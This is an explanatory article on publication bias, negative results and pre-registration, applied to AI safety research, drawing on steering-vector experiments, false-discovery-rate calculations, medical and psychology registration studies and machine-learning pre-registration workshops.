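# Negative results and pre-registration in AI safety research

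## Publication bias and pre-registration explained

Publication bias is the tendency of researchers to write up positive findings, and of journals and conferences to accept them, more often than negative ones. In pre-registration, a remedy that began with clinical trials, researchers deposit a time-stamped statement of their hypothesis, design and planned analysis before collecting or seeing any data. Both matter to AI safety because much of the research tests methods for making AI systems less harmful or easier to oversee, or for revealing how they work. Some of these methods don't work, and nobody can tell from the published papers how many.

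Alex Turner and Mark Kurzeja ran one such test on Google's Gemini models. They studied steering vectors, which are lists of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activations while it runs to push its behaviour in some direction. Their baseline, the simpler or existing method against which researchers compare a new one, was prompting. On an early version of Gemini 1.5, vectors they trained with a technique called BiDPO raised scores on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, by more than 10% and mostly left the model's other abilities intact. On the next version, prompting was much more effective and the vectors could not beat it, and the project ended.

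Turner and Kurzeja published the result, called it "largely negative" and ran a postmortem on it. If they had kept it to themselves, a second team that had read only about successful steering methods would have built much the same set-up and perhaps seen the same early gains. If that team happened to be using a model that responds poorly to prompts, it might have stopped there and written a positive paper. The team would have lost some months of work, and everyone else might have been left with a false impression of the method.

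Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, complain of the same waste in machine learning generally, where researchers repeat experiments that others have tried but never published. A forum post on a possible registry, *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments*, cautions that a past failure is close to no evidence if you doubt the competence of the people who ran the project. A bare note that "we tried this and it didn't work" may therefore tell readers little. A postmortem helps because readers can judge the execution for themselves.

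### What a failed experiment can mean

People use the word "failed" loosely. *My minor AI safety research projects Q3 2025* stopped using it after readers complained about its use for negative, trivial and inconclusive results that still showed something. The complaint was reasonable, since these outcomes support quite different conclusions.

A negative result is a finding that a method did not do what its designers intended, or did no better than a simpler alternative. For example, suppose a model gives harmful answers to 10% of a set of hostile prompts, and the set is large enough to measure changes in that rate reliably. A training method meant to lower the rate brings it down to 7%, but a one-line instruction in the prompt brings it down to 4%. The result is negative because the training method, despite having a real effect, gives no reason to use it over the instruction.

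A null result is a test that found no statistically reliable difference. On its own, it doesn't show whether there is no effect or too little data to detect one. Suppose researchers test a training method meant to reduce harmful answers, using 100 prompts with the training and 100 without, and count 7 harmful answers with it and 10 without it. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of improvements that fit the data, runs from about minus 5 percentage points to plus 11. The result is inconclusive because the method could make things worse or eliminate the problem. An inconclusive result was likely because the experiment had very little statistical power, which is the probability that a study detects an effect of a given size if the effect is real. With 100 prompts per group, a method that halved the rate of harmful answers would produce a reliable difference only about one time in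 four.

With 10,000 prompts in each group, and 990 harmful answers in one against 1,000 in the other, the interval shrinks to less than one percentage point in either direction. The null result is now informative, because any benefit is probably smaller than one percentage point. Researchers can test this formally with an equivalence test, which checks whether an effect lies inside a margin they consider too small to matter. A larger sample doesn't settle the question, though, if someone mislabelled the answers or the training code had a bug.

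A failed replication is a repeat of a positive study in which the original effect does not appear. It is evidence against a specific published claim, and the strength of that evidence depends on why the results differ. The original result may have been luck, the repeat may have been too small or badly run, or the conditions may have changed. The steering vectors were close to this last case, since the gain over prompting may have been real on the first version of Gemini and absent on the second. If so, the original finding holds for the first version but does not show that steering beats prompting in general.

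### How a filtered record misleads

If a field tests 100 candidate methods and 10 of them work, experiments with 80% power will detect 8 of the 10 on average. With a 5% false-positive rate, an average of 4.5 of the 90 useless methods will also pass by luck. That makes 12.5 positive results, of which 4.5, or 36%, are false. *An investigation of the false discovery rate and the misinterpretation of p-values* (Colquhoun, 2014) works through the same example with 1,000 tests to show why a 5% threshold can leave more than 5% of positive results false. The threshold sets the share of useless methods that pass, but the share of positive results that are false also depends on how many of the tested methods work.

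The other 87.5 tests came out negative, and 98% of those results are correct. Publishing only positive results therefore leaves out this group and keeps the one in which more than a third are wrong. This comparison shouldn't be given too much weight because, as Colquhoun points out, the negatives are mostly right because most of the candidates do not work. But a researcher choosing what to try next would still like to know which candidates tested negative.

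The calculation depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is a guess. *A counterview of ‘An investigation of the false discovery rate’* makes this objection and points out that if scientists' hypotheses are right 55% of the time, only about 5% of their positive results are false. Nobody knows the figure for safety methods, and it is hard to see how anyone could estimate it while failures go unpublished. Low statistical power, on the other hand, raises the share of positive results that are false. *Why Is It so Hard to Do Good Science?* repeats the calculation at 30% power, a level common in published neuroscience, and finds that 60% of positive results are false. True positives also tend to overstate the size of the effect. When Colquhoun simulated experiments with a true difference of 1, those that passed the significance test showed an average difference of 1.14, because experiments that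 overestimate the difference by chance are more likely to pass.

So far, each experiment has had a single analysis. In practice, researchers can choose their data, metric, model and test after seeing how each choice affects the result. These choices are called researcher degrees of freedom. Suppose researchers try five independent analyses and report the best. A useless method then has about a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of producing at least one positive result, so 90 useless methods produce about 20 false positives. Nearly all 10 good methods also test positive, so about 67% of the positive results are false.

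| Assumptions, for 100 methods | True positives | False positives | Share of positives that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 work, 80% power, one analysis | 8 | 4.5 | 36% |
| 10 work, 30% power, one analysis | 3 | 4.5 | 60% |
| 50 work, 80% power, one analysis | 40 | 2.5 | 6% |
| 10 work, 80% power, best of five independent analyses | 10 | 20 | 67% |

Real analyses are correlated, which lowers the last figure. Five measures of a model's honesty will tend to rise and fall together. If they were perfectly correlated, five analyses would amount to one and the share would drop back to 36%, so the true share for five attempts lies between 36% and the last figure. But five is a modest number of attempts in machine learning. Bell and Kampman describe researchers searching over hyperparameters (the settings of a training run, such as its learning rate) until the desired result appears, or trying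 various ideas against a benchmark and publishing the most promising. In *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Ioannidis (2005) mentioned artificial intelligence methods as an example of analysis still at an experimental stage, where researchers report only the "best" results.

The number of attempts is also growing because AI systems now make some of them. In August 2026, Anthropic described automated researchers that propose training methods and data to improve results on several public safety benchmarks at once, for ten kinds of failure such as deception and sycophancy. With that many attempts on the same benchmarks, luck alone should produce some improvement. The strongest methods also helped on a held-out benchmark, which is stronger evidence because a lucky fit to the original benchmarks would have no particular reason to carry over.

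The same problem can arise when no researcher does anything wrong. Suppose five teams test the same useless method, each with one analysis chosen beforehand. The chance that at least one team sees a positive result is again 23%. If only that team publishes, readers find one careful experiment in favour of the method and nothing against it.

Including the four missing results would sharply lower the probability that the method works. In a field where 10% of methods work, one positive result raises that probability from 10% to 64%. If the same result came alongside four nulls, and all five tests were independent with 80% power, the probability would fall below 0.5%, because a method that works would almost never fail four out of five such tests. The published experiment is the same in both cases, so readers could not tell them apart by checking it for flaws.

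Ioannidis gives a formula for any number of teams. The probability that a claimed finding is true is *R*(1 − βⁿ) / (*R* + 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ − *R*βⁿ), where *R* is the ratio of true to false hypotheses in the field, α is the false-positive rate, β is one minus the power and *n* is the number of teams. With *R* = 1/9, α = 0.05, β = 0.2 and *n* = 5, the probability is 33%, the complement of the 67% above. His corollary is that an isolated positive finding is less likely to be true the more teams are studying the same question.

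Ioannidis's larger claim, that most published research findings are false, is more disputable. In a reply that shares his main title, *Why Most Published Research Findings Are False*, Goodman and Greenland (2007) agreed that there are more false claims than many people suspect. But they found his proof partly circular, because his model severely limits how much any study can count as evidence and therefore produces low probabilities. Their criticism of "most" seems right, but it doesn't challenge the direction of the effect.

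Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens (2007) showed in *Most Published Research Findings Are False* that, in the same framework, replication substantially lowers the share of positive results that are false. In the example with 100 methods and one analysis each, if a second team repeats each of the 12.5 positive experiments at the same power, about 6.4 true positives and 0.2 false ones remain, and the false share falls from 36% to about 3%. This only works if failed replications also reach readers.

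In *Estimating statistical power, posterior probability and publication bias of psychological research*, Ingre and Nilsonne (2018) modelled the strength of publication bias in psychology. They used the results of a large project that reproduced 36% of published findings. Assuming that 90% of findings in the literature are positive, they estimated that researchers observed negative evidence 55 to 98 times for each negative result published. This range comes from a model, so it deserves some caution. AI safety has no comparable estimate.

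### Exploratory and confirmatory work

Trying five analyses is acceptable in exploratory work, which searches for hypotheses by examining the data in many ways. Confirmatory work tests a hypothesis that the researchers fixed in advance. In *The preregistration revolution*, Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues (2018) call the products of exploratory work postdictions and those of confirmatory work predictions. They argue that research loses credibility when people mistake postdictions for tested predictions.

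*Preregistration of exploratory research* states that the same data cannot both generate a hypothesis and test it. Suppose a team tries a lie detector for language models on twenty datasets and notices that it does well on the four with long conversations. The team could reasonably hypothesize that the detector works on long conversations, but it would need new conversations to test this. The original four datasets would fit the hypothesis even if the pattern were luck, because the hypothesis came from them.

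In *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields*, Lange, Wilcke and colleagues (2025) applied the distinction between exploratory and confirmatory research to research on methods, which is the relevant kind here. They say exploratory research should be sensitive, accepting false alarms to avoid missing something that might work, while confirmatory research should be specific and weed out those false alarms. They surveyed 115 papers from two biostatistics journals and found that 106 (92%) evaluated a method proposed in the same paper. Only one paper stated its hypotheses explicitly. Phrases such as "as expected" were frequent, which suggests that the other researchers also had expectations but did not write them down first.

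Lange and colleagues consider the first evaluation of a new method nearly always exploratory, however many significance tests it contains. Nobody yet has the evidence to plan a precise test. The inventors know their own method better than its rivals and want it to win, and the evaluation often reuses datasets that guided the method's development. Their survey covered biostatistics, but the description seems to fit a typical paper that introduces a safety technique and reports how well it performed. Such a paper can be excellent work and is a reason to run a confirmatory test, but it is a mistake to treat it as one.

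Some authors find the labels "confirmatory" and "exploratory" too crude. *A critique of using the labels confirmatory and exploratory* observes that people often equate "confirmatory" with "planned", although a researcher can plan an analysis without having a hypothesis to test. *The preregistration revolution needs to distinguish between predictions and analyses* makes a related complaint about registering studies. Registering a directional prediction makes clear where the hypothesis came from, while registering an analysis plan limits false positives, and a researcher can do either without the other.

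### The parts of a pre-registration

Researchers submit the plan to a public site such as the Open Science Framework or AsPredicted, which records the date. AsPredicted's form suits experiments with human participants, so *Preregistering NLP Research* (2021) proposes separate questions for studies of language technology, including what researchers aim to learn from error analysis and how they will analyse the output. A plan for the steering experiment might contain the following, with invented details.

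1. Hypothesis: on a named version of a named model, the steering vector raises accuracy on truthfulness questions by at least three points more than the best prompt does. The statement gives a direction and a size, and it can turn out false.
2. Sample: which questions, how many, and how many training runs from different random starts, together with a calculation showing that this is enough to detect a three-point difference.
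3. Baseline: a prompt with worked examples, on which the researchers will spend as much tuning effort as on the vector. Without this line they could pick a weak prompt later on.
4. Primary measure: the share of correct answers on one benchmark. The researchers may report other measures, but those do not decide the hypothesis.
5. Exclusions: which answers or runs they will discard, for instance garbled output or a crashed run, and how they will count them.
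6. Stopping rule: data collection ends after the stated number of runs, whatever the results look like. Researchers who test after every batch and stop at the first significant difference end up with far more than 5% false positives.
7. Analysis: the statistical test, the threshold, and the outcome that will count as failure. Bell and Kampman suggest that a plan in deep learning should also state the range of hyperparameters, or at least the procedure for choosing them.
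8. Deviations: a dated log of every departure from the plan, with the reason. It helps to record whether the researchers had already seen results at that point.

*Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a preprint on human decision-making, is a recent example of pre-registration from outside AI safety. Its registered plan specified the model to fit, the single quantity that would decide the hypothesis, the rule for when the hypothesis failed, and further checks that could probe the result but not overturn a failure. The preprint lists departures from the plan separately.

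Pre-registration is less straightforward for AI researchers who use public benchmarks, because they may know the data well before they write a plan. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* defends registration even then, because it still helps separate predictions from patterns that someone had already noticed. The protection is weaker, though, since a time stamp proves when the plan existed but not what data the researchers had seen by then.

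Other weaknesses apply to any kind of data. One researcher interviewed for *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling* (2023) said that a motivated author could register a plan and then depart from it without others necessarily noticing. Waldron and Allen (2022), in *Not all pre-registrations are equal*, warn that some formats allow flexible analyses to pass as confirmatory. A plan to "evaluate truthfulness" that doesn't name a benchmark would rule out almost nothing. Even a plan followed exactly covers only one of the possible analyses, so Bell and Kampman recommend also running all the reasonable alternatives to see whether the conclusion holds.

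Registered reports add a journal's acceptance to pre-registration. Researchers submit their question and method, reviewers judge these before any results exist, and the journal accepts the paper in principle. According to *Replicability and Reproducibility in Comparative Psychology*, participating journals agree not to revoke that acceptance because of the results, though they may still reject the paper on other grounds. Discussions often confuse registered reports with plain registration. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (2023) points out that writers on the subject leave it ambiguous whether anyone reviews the plan.

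The ambiguity matters because the two practices solve different problems. Plain registration limits the choices that authors can make after seeing the data. In the example with five analyses, it lowers the share of false positives from 67% back to 36%, provided that authors keep to their plans. It cannot lower the share further because the remaining errors come from chance and from the scarcity of good methods. It also doesn't solve the problem of the five blameless teams, who can all register properly and still leave four null results unpublished. With a public registry, a reader who finds five plans and one paper can ask about the other four, but only publication regardless of outcome ensures that the reader can see their results. Forde and Paganini (2019), in *The Scientific Method in the Science of Machine Learning*, cite a study of 127 registered reports from biomedicine and psychology,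 61% of which published negative results.

Committing to publish every result can be a problem in AI safety because some results are information hazards, true findings whose publication could help someone cause harm. *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* argues that registration should not oblige researchers to publish such findings, and notes that withholding results after a public registration may itself reveal too much.

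### Why the stakes differ for safety methods

In much of science, a false positive mainly wastes the time of people who build on it. A false positive about a safety method can do more harm, because a company may rely on the method when it decides whether to release a model. Suppose a monitoring system appears to catch 95% of dangerous requests but actually catches half. The company may have dropped some other precaution because of the 95% figure. Forde and Paganini argue more generally that unreliable findings are most troubling in deployed systems, whose errors have consequences in the world.

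Many safety claims are also unusual in asserting that something does not happen, for example that a model does not deceive its overseers or does not help a novice make a weapon. People making such a claim hope for a null result, and the easiest way to get one is to run a weak experiment. If testers try 300 prompts and see no dangerous answers, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (at 95% confidence), which would mean about 10,000 dangerous answers in a million similar requests.

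Publication bias can also favour negative results. If five groups look for a dangerous behaviour and one finds it, someone may prefer to leave out the positive finding. The choice of what to test can mislead as well. *2025 Q1* (2025), a newsletter from the research organisation FAR.AI, criticises evaluating models only after developers have applied their safety measures, since this hides what the underlying model can do and gives a misleading impression of safety. A pre-registration for this kind of test has to state which version of the model the testers will examine, how hard they will try to provoke the behaviour, and what failure rate they must rule out before anyone calls the model safe.

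## What registration changed in medicine and psychology

Medicine is a good field for counting unpublished results, because drug companies must report trials to regulators even if they never publish them. To sell a drug in the United States, a company must register the trials supporting its application with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and set their methods in advance. It later submits the results and raw data, which the agency's statisticians analyze themselves. The FDA's files therefore include failed trials as well as successful ones.

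### Antidepressant trials

In *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008) compared the FDA's files on 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with what journals published about them. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those. It had judged the other 36 negative or questionable. Of these, 22 were never published, 11 were published as positive, and 3 were published with conclusions that matched the FDA's. As a result, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared to favour the drug, whereas the FDA had judged only 38 of all 74 (51%) positive.

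The drugs did beat placebos on average, but by less than the journal articles reported. The average benefit was 0.31 standard deviations in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the articles, about a third higher.

The 11 false successes came from outcome switching, in which authors replace the measure they had named as primary with one that looks better. In all 11 trials the primary measure showed no significant difference. Nine of the articles left that measure out, and the other two gave it less prominence than a favourable result.

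This comparison is unusually clean because it uses the same trials on both sides, so differences in patients, drugs or hypotheses cannot explain the gap. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had withheld the missing trials or journals had rejected them. Registration alone did not prevent the gap, since all 74 trials had a plan on file. The plans protected the FDA from switched outcomes but did little for readers, who could not easily see them. For the eight older drugs, Turner's team relied on copies of the FDA's reviews that colleagues had obtained through freedom-of-information requests.

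Public registration came later. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that it would require advance registration for publication. A 2007 US law required public registration for many trials and called for a public database of results. In an update also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the comparison for 30 trials of four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. All 15 positive trials were published as positive. Of the 15 negative trials, 7 (47%) were published as negative, compared with 11% of the older negative trials. The inflation in the average benefit fell from 0.10 standard deviations to 0.05.

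It is harder to say how much of this improvement came from registration. The update credits the policy changes with a major role but says that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have had the same effect without them. The 15 negative trials also aren't fully independent, because a company tends to treat all its trials of a drug alike. Journals reported all five negative trials of the two newest drugs as negative, but did so for two of the five on desvenlafaxine and none of the five on vilazodone, which a review article called "astonishingly unfavorable".

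The update's list of trials offers a more direct clue that public registration may help get negative results published. Six of the eight negative trials with a public registry number were published as negative, compared with one of the seven without a number. All six trials that were never published lacked a number. However, five of the seven trials without a number were the vilazodone trials, so one company's habits could explain most of the difference.

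### Heart trials before and after 2000

Companies controlled the antidepressant trials and could leave them unpublished. Large publicly funded trials are nearly always published, so researchers can use them to study the choice of outcomes separately from non-publication. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none had been registered on the public site ClinicalTrials.gov before publication, and 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome. All 25 later trials had been registered before publication, and only 2 (8%) showed a significant benefit.

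Kaplan and Irvin suspect that researchers in the earlier period could measure many outcomes and present the most successful one as the main outcome. Of the 25 later trials, they found that 12 had a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the declared one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome afterwards, about half of the later trials could have reported a success, close to the earlier rate.

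Registration may not have caused the drop, and Kaplan and Irvin say that their design does not allow causal conclusions. Every trial after 2000 was registered and no trial before 2000 was, so anything else that changed around then could have caused the drop. Ordinary cardiac care improved, which left less room for a new treatment to help. The institute also took a direct part in nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas independent investigators had started most of the earlier ones. In addition, 18 of the 25 registered trials received their first funding before ClinicalTrials.gov opened in 2000, so registration could not have shaped how those trials were designed, though it may have limited what the researchers could report.

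The later trials also tended to measure outcomes that are harder to improve. By a rough count from Kaplan and Irvin's tables, about half of the earlier trials measured things such as blood pressure, weight or the state of an artery, while only four of the later ones did. The rest counted deaths, heart attacks and other events. This does not account for the drop, because among the trials that counted events, 7 of 14 showed a benefit before 2000 and 1 of 21 did afterwards.

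Deaths from any cause might help separate the explanations, because researchers have little discretion in how they count deaths. Treatment reduced deaths in five of the earlier trials and in one or none of the later ones, depending on how one counts a trial that stopped early. If that decline is real, something other than the choice of outcomes must have changed as well. But with so few trials, the difference is not statistically reliable.

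### Registered reports in psychology

In psychology, registered reports and ordinary papers have appeared side by side since 2013, so the two can be compared over the same years. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 registered reports with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The data supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. An earlier version of the study, *Positive result rates in psychology*, found its ordinary papers by searching psychology journals for variants of the phrase "test the hypothesis", and counted partial support as support.

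Allen and Mehler (2019), in *Open science challenges, benefits and tips in early career and beyond*, counted every hypothesis in each report instead of only the first. The 113 registered reports, from biomedicine and psychology, contained 296 hypotheses, and the data failed to support 60.5% of them. This is apparently the source of the 61% from Forde and Paganini, which would make their figure a share of hypotheses, not of reports. Allen and Mehler compared their result with earlier estimates that only 5% to 20% of findings in ordinary papers are null. They call the comparison exploratory because those estimates come from other surveys that counted differently.

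Researchers choose which studies to submit as registered reports, which could produce part of the gap. Someone who expects a hypothesis to fail has more reason to want guaranteed publication than someone who expects success. Many registered reports also repeat earlier studies, sometimes because people already doubt them. Allen and Mehler's figures allow a partial check on these effects. The data failed to support 66.0% of the hypotheses in replications and 54.5% of those in original research. Replications therefore raise the overall figure a little, but more than half of the hypotheses in original research were also unsupported.

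A difference in risk can't account for the 96% either. A study with 90% power misses a real effect one time in ten, so even if every hypothesis in the ordinary papers had been true, only about 90% should have succeeded. Few psychology studies have that much power, and presumably some of the hypotheses were false. Counting partial support as success makes the figure more plausible, but 96% is still hard to reach without some filtering of results. The 44% is much easier to explain. With 90% power and a 5% false-positive rate, it is roughly what we would expect if 46% of the hypotheses were true. Selection may well be why the registered reports have 44% rather than, say, 60%.

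*Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes an experiment in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with ordinary papers on similar topics. They rated the registered reports as more rigorous and found no difference in novelty or creativity. So authors do not seem to use the format to offload dull or careless work, although the ratings don't measure how likely the hypotheses were to be true.

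Comparisons that include plain registration, without a journal's prior acceptance, give smaller gaps or none. *Preregistration in practice* cites two that mixed plain registration with prior acceptance, by Schäfer and Schwarz and by Toth and colleagues, and reports its own comparison restricted to plain registration. *Study preregistration* (Wiseman and Watt, 2026) summarises this work and adds a new case from parapsychology, the study of alleged psychic abilities. *Registered reports* (Wiseman, Watt and Kornbrot, 2019) describes an older case, a parapsychology journal that as early as the 1970s reviewed some studies before their results existed.

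| Comparison | Type of registration | Positive results, registered | Positive results, unregistered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheel and colleagues | Registered reports | 44% | 96% |
| Schäfer and Schwarz | Mixed | 64% | 79% |
| Toth and colleagues | Mixed | 48% | 66% |
| *Preregistration in practice* | Plain registration | about 68% | about 68% |
| Wiseman and Watt | Registry that reviews plans (parapsychology) | 16% | 47% |
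| Wiseman and colleagues | Early registered reports (parapsychology) | 8% | 28% |

The studies in *Preregistration in practice* had entered a competition to promote registration or had earned a journal's badge for it. One possible explanation for its null result is that both of its groups consist of published papers, so a registered study that failed and went unpublished would not appear in either. The evidence on plain registration is mixed, however. Schäfer and Schwarz found similar average effect sizes in registered reports and in other registered papers (0.18 and 0.22), both well below what is usual in unregistered work.

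Parapsychology is a useful test case because, if psychic abilities don't exist, all the hypotheses are false, and the registered ones cannot be riskier than the others. Wiseman and Watt examined 38 confirmatory studies from a registry at the University of Edinburgh, where administrators review each plan, ask for changes to almost all of them and do not allow withdrawals once testing has begun. The data supported 16 of the 100 registered hypotheses, compared with 95 of 204 in unregistered studies from the same journals and years.

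This weakens the objection about risk but leaves others. More careful researchers may be more likely to register, and Wiseman and Watt warn that the groups may differ in power, quality and opportunities for fraud. Watt also helped to found the registry, and all the analyses in the paper were exploratory. If there are no real effects, about 5% of the hypotheses should have succeeded by luck, but 16% did. Either some of the effects are real or registration left other faults in place, such as poor randomisation or participants picking up cues by ordinary means. Some negative results may also be missing, since eight of the registry's 53 confirmatory studies had not yet returned results and five had stopped early.

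### How registration fails

A registered outcome constrains authors only if someone compares it with the paper. The COMPare project, led by Ben Goldacre at Oxford, did this for 67 trials published in five leading medical journals in late 2015. It found that 58 either left out outcomes the researchers had specified or added new ones without saying so. The team wrote to the journals about all 58, and the journals printed 23 of the letters. Wiseman and Watt cite a lower figure, about a third of registered trials, but it covers only discrepancies in the primary outcome.

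The antidepressant trials show how much such changes can hide. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy* examines 105 of them, of which the FDA considered 52 negative or questionable. Journals published 25 of the 52. Ten of those were reported as positive because their authors omitted unfavourable outcomes or switched the primary and secondary ones. Five more had abstracts that claimed the treatment worked, so only 10 of the 52 were published clearly as failures.

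Authors can also obscure a negative result while technically publishing it. *Hiding negative trials by pooling them* re-examined the 74 older trials and found that 23 had appeared only in articles that combined several trials. Most of these articles did not examine whether the drug beat a placebo, and only 5% reached a negative conclusion, always about safety. One duloxetine trial appeared in 44 such articles and another in 36. A registry that recorded only whether a study had led to a publication would have counted both as published.

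Registration can also fail because the plan is incomplete. Allen and Mehler observe that some registrations give a hypothesis but no analysis plan. They argue that such a registration may stop authors from inventing the hypothesis after seeing the results, but does little to stop them from trying analyses until one supports it. Economists who register only the hypothesis that a training course raises income, for example, can still choose between hourly and yearly income, decide whether to include people who dropped out, and pick the other variables to adjust for.

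Abel Brodeur and colleagues examined nearly 16,000 test results from published economics experiments, looking for a pile-up just inside the threshold of statistical significance, a sign that authors or journals have selected for significant results. Registered studies without a detailed analysis plan showed about as much of a pile-up as unregistered ones, while those with such a plan showed less. The selection objection applies here too, because economists who write detailed plans may be more careful in other ways, but the finding is consistent with the mechanism.

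Even advocates of registration can misreport what they registered. In 2023 John Protzko and colleagues reported in *Nature Human Behaviour* that newly discovered findings in social science had replicated at a high rate across four laboratories, and they credited rigorous practices, including pre-registration. The journal retracted the paper in September 2024. The teams had registered their individual experiments, but not the measures and analyses behind the main claim, although they stated in the paper that they had. The project had begun as a study of whether effects shrink as researchers repeat an experiment. To discover that the main claim was not preregistered, a reader would have had to look for it in the plans.

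Registered reports close some of these gaps. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can make only minor changes after acceptance, which the editor must approve. Legal duties seem to need similar supervision. Turner and colleagues note in their 2022 update that US authorities had left uncollected more than $5 billion in potential fines for unreported trials, and that many journals that officially required prior registration still published trials without it.

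### What carries over to computational experiments

Outcome switching can also happen in tests of AI models. Researchers can register one benchmark and report another, or keep the benchmark and change how they score the answers. As in medicine, the remedy is for someone other than the authors to check the paper against the plan. Pooling results can also mislead in AI tests, since an average over twelve benchmarks can hide a failure on the most important one.

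The date on a registered plan is much weaker evidence in AI safety research than in medicine. A drug trial takes years and involves hospitals and hundreds of patients, so a company would find it very hard to run one in secret, see the result and then register it as new. A researcher can often evaluate a model overnight and leave no trace outside the laboratory's own logs. After enough private attempts, one will give a positive result by chance, and the researcher can then register that set-up. If the model's answers are deterministic, or the set of questions is large, the "confirmatory" run will give much the same result.

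To guard against plans written after the results are known, a plan can require data that nobody could have seen when it was filed. The data could come from new questions, new training runs, or a model that its developer has not yet released. An outside group could also hold the test questions and run the analysis itself, which is close to what the FDA does with raw data. Anyone who doubts an evaluation can run it again for a small fraction of the cost of a clinical trial, as long as the developer still provides access to the same version of the model.

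Exploratory work is harder to register. Bell and Kampman note that even psychologists disagree about whether registration suits computational modelling, since nobody can predict which model settings will work. They suggest running a series of preliminary experiments and keeping them clearly separate from the test. This is easier in computing than in medicine, where a pilot study needs its own patients. A team can tune its method on old questions, measure how much the score varies between training runs, and use that variation to decide how many runs the real test needs. Forde and Paganini recommend a similar practice from particle physics, where researchers estimate an experiment's sensitivity before collecting any data. Forde and Paganini think it plausible that many claimed improvements in machine learning are too small for the experiments behind them to detect.

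In Allen and Mehler's experience, registration and the other demands of open research can easily double the length of a project. Psychologists can usually accept that, since people will not have changed much in the meantime. But when a test of a safety method is delayed by several months, the developer may have replaced the model by then, leaving the registered baseline out of date.

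## Trials of pre-registration in machine learning

A small group of researchers ran three workshops to see whether registered reports could work in machine learning. The first was at the International Conference on Computer Vision (ICCV) in 2019, and the others were at NeurIPS in 2020 and 2021. The organisers had to fit planning, reviewing and experiments into a few months, so the workshops also tested whether registration can keep up with a fast-moving field.

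In their call for papers for the first workshop, *Should We Preregister Experiments In Computer Vision?*, Henriques, Albanie and colleagues (2019) wrote that reviewers are tempted to favour small gains on benchmarks over other scientific merits, which kills many good ideas early. Authors may then add unrelated improvements to beat the best existing score, and readers can't tell how much the main idea contributed. The organisers also made the common complaint that groups repeat one another's unpublished failures.

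### How the workshops worked

The site of the 2021 workshop, *Pre-registration in a nutshell*, gives the fullest account of the process.

1. Proposal: by 19 September 2021, authors submitted up to five pages describing a hypothesis and the experiments that would test it, without any results.
2. Review: reviewers had about a week to judge the plan, and authors could reply in early October. With no scores to compare, reviewers had to assess the argument for the idea and the quality of the design.
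3. Acceptance: the organisers announced their decisions on 22 October, and authors presented their proposals at the workshop on 13 December.
4. Experiments: authors had until 7 May 2022 to run the experiments and write them up.
5. Results paper: authors added their results to the proposal, preferably in no more than four extra pages. A second review checked whether they had made a "good-faith attempt" to complete the planned experiments, and the paper then appeared in a journal-style series of proceedings.

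The whole process took less than eight months. The 2019 workshop was faster still and allowed 11 weeks for experiments.

The second review protected negative results, because failing to beat a rival method was not a reason for rejection. But authors could choose not to submit their results, so a failed experiment could still go unreported.

The proceedings of the 2020 workshop, PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning*, contain 23 papers and a preface. The programme by Bertinetto, Henriques and colleagues (2020), *The pre-registration experiment*, lists eight contributed talks. All but one have a paper of the same title in the proceedings. The exception is a talk on antagonistic agents in Markov games, whose authors may have changed the title, published elsewhere or stopped work on it. In 2021 the workshop accepted ten proposals, fewer than half the number that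 must have passed review in 2020.

### Four disappointing results

The four 2020 papers described here were chosen because their results were disappointing, so they don't indicate how many of the 23 had disappointing results. None of them cleanly shows that an idea is wrong, and they fall short of that in different ways.

In *Evaluating Adversarial Robustness in Simulated Cerebellum*, Liu, Li and Chen (2020) studied adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes, often invisible to people, that make a model give wrong answers. They predicted that a network would be harder to fool if it had three features of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in learning movements: great width, sparse wiring and a lasting weakening of some connections. They imitated the weakening by subtracting a running average from the network's signals.

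The researchers called their results negative. On images of handwritten digits, an attack that alters the image in many small steps reduced the cerebellum model's accuracy to 55.8% when the total change was small and 4.9% when it was larger. A conventional network scored 48.2% and 0.0%. However, a basic version of the model without the sparse wiring and the weakening scored only 14.8% and 1.2%, so adding these features nearly quadrupled accuracy under the milder attack. Other researchers might have called that a success. The negative verdict is reasonable because the model's accuracy still collapsed under the stronger attack, but the plan had not stated how large an improvement would count as a success.

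Liu and colleagues had not planned their most striking result. When the network handled images one at a time instead of in batches of 50, its accuracy under the milder attack rose to 95.2%. This could have been the main result of an ordinary paper, but they put it in an appendix and suspected that they had not tuned the attack properly for this setting. A check in their plan supports the suspicion. They had written that a many-step attack should always do more damage than a single-step one, but here the single-step attack did more, reducing accuracy to 89.0%.

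Their list of departures from the plan is short and the departures are mostly harmless, but it omits a change in the main attack's step size, from 0.01 in the plan to 0.1 in the appendix. The omission is minor because the plan allowed for tuning the attack, but a reader would only find it by comparing the two tables, much as the COMPare team had to for medical trials.

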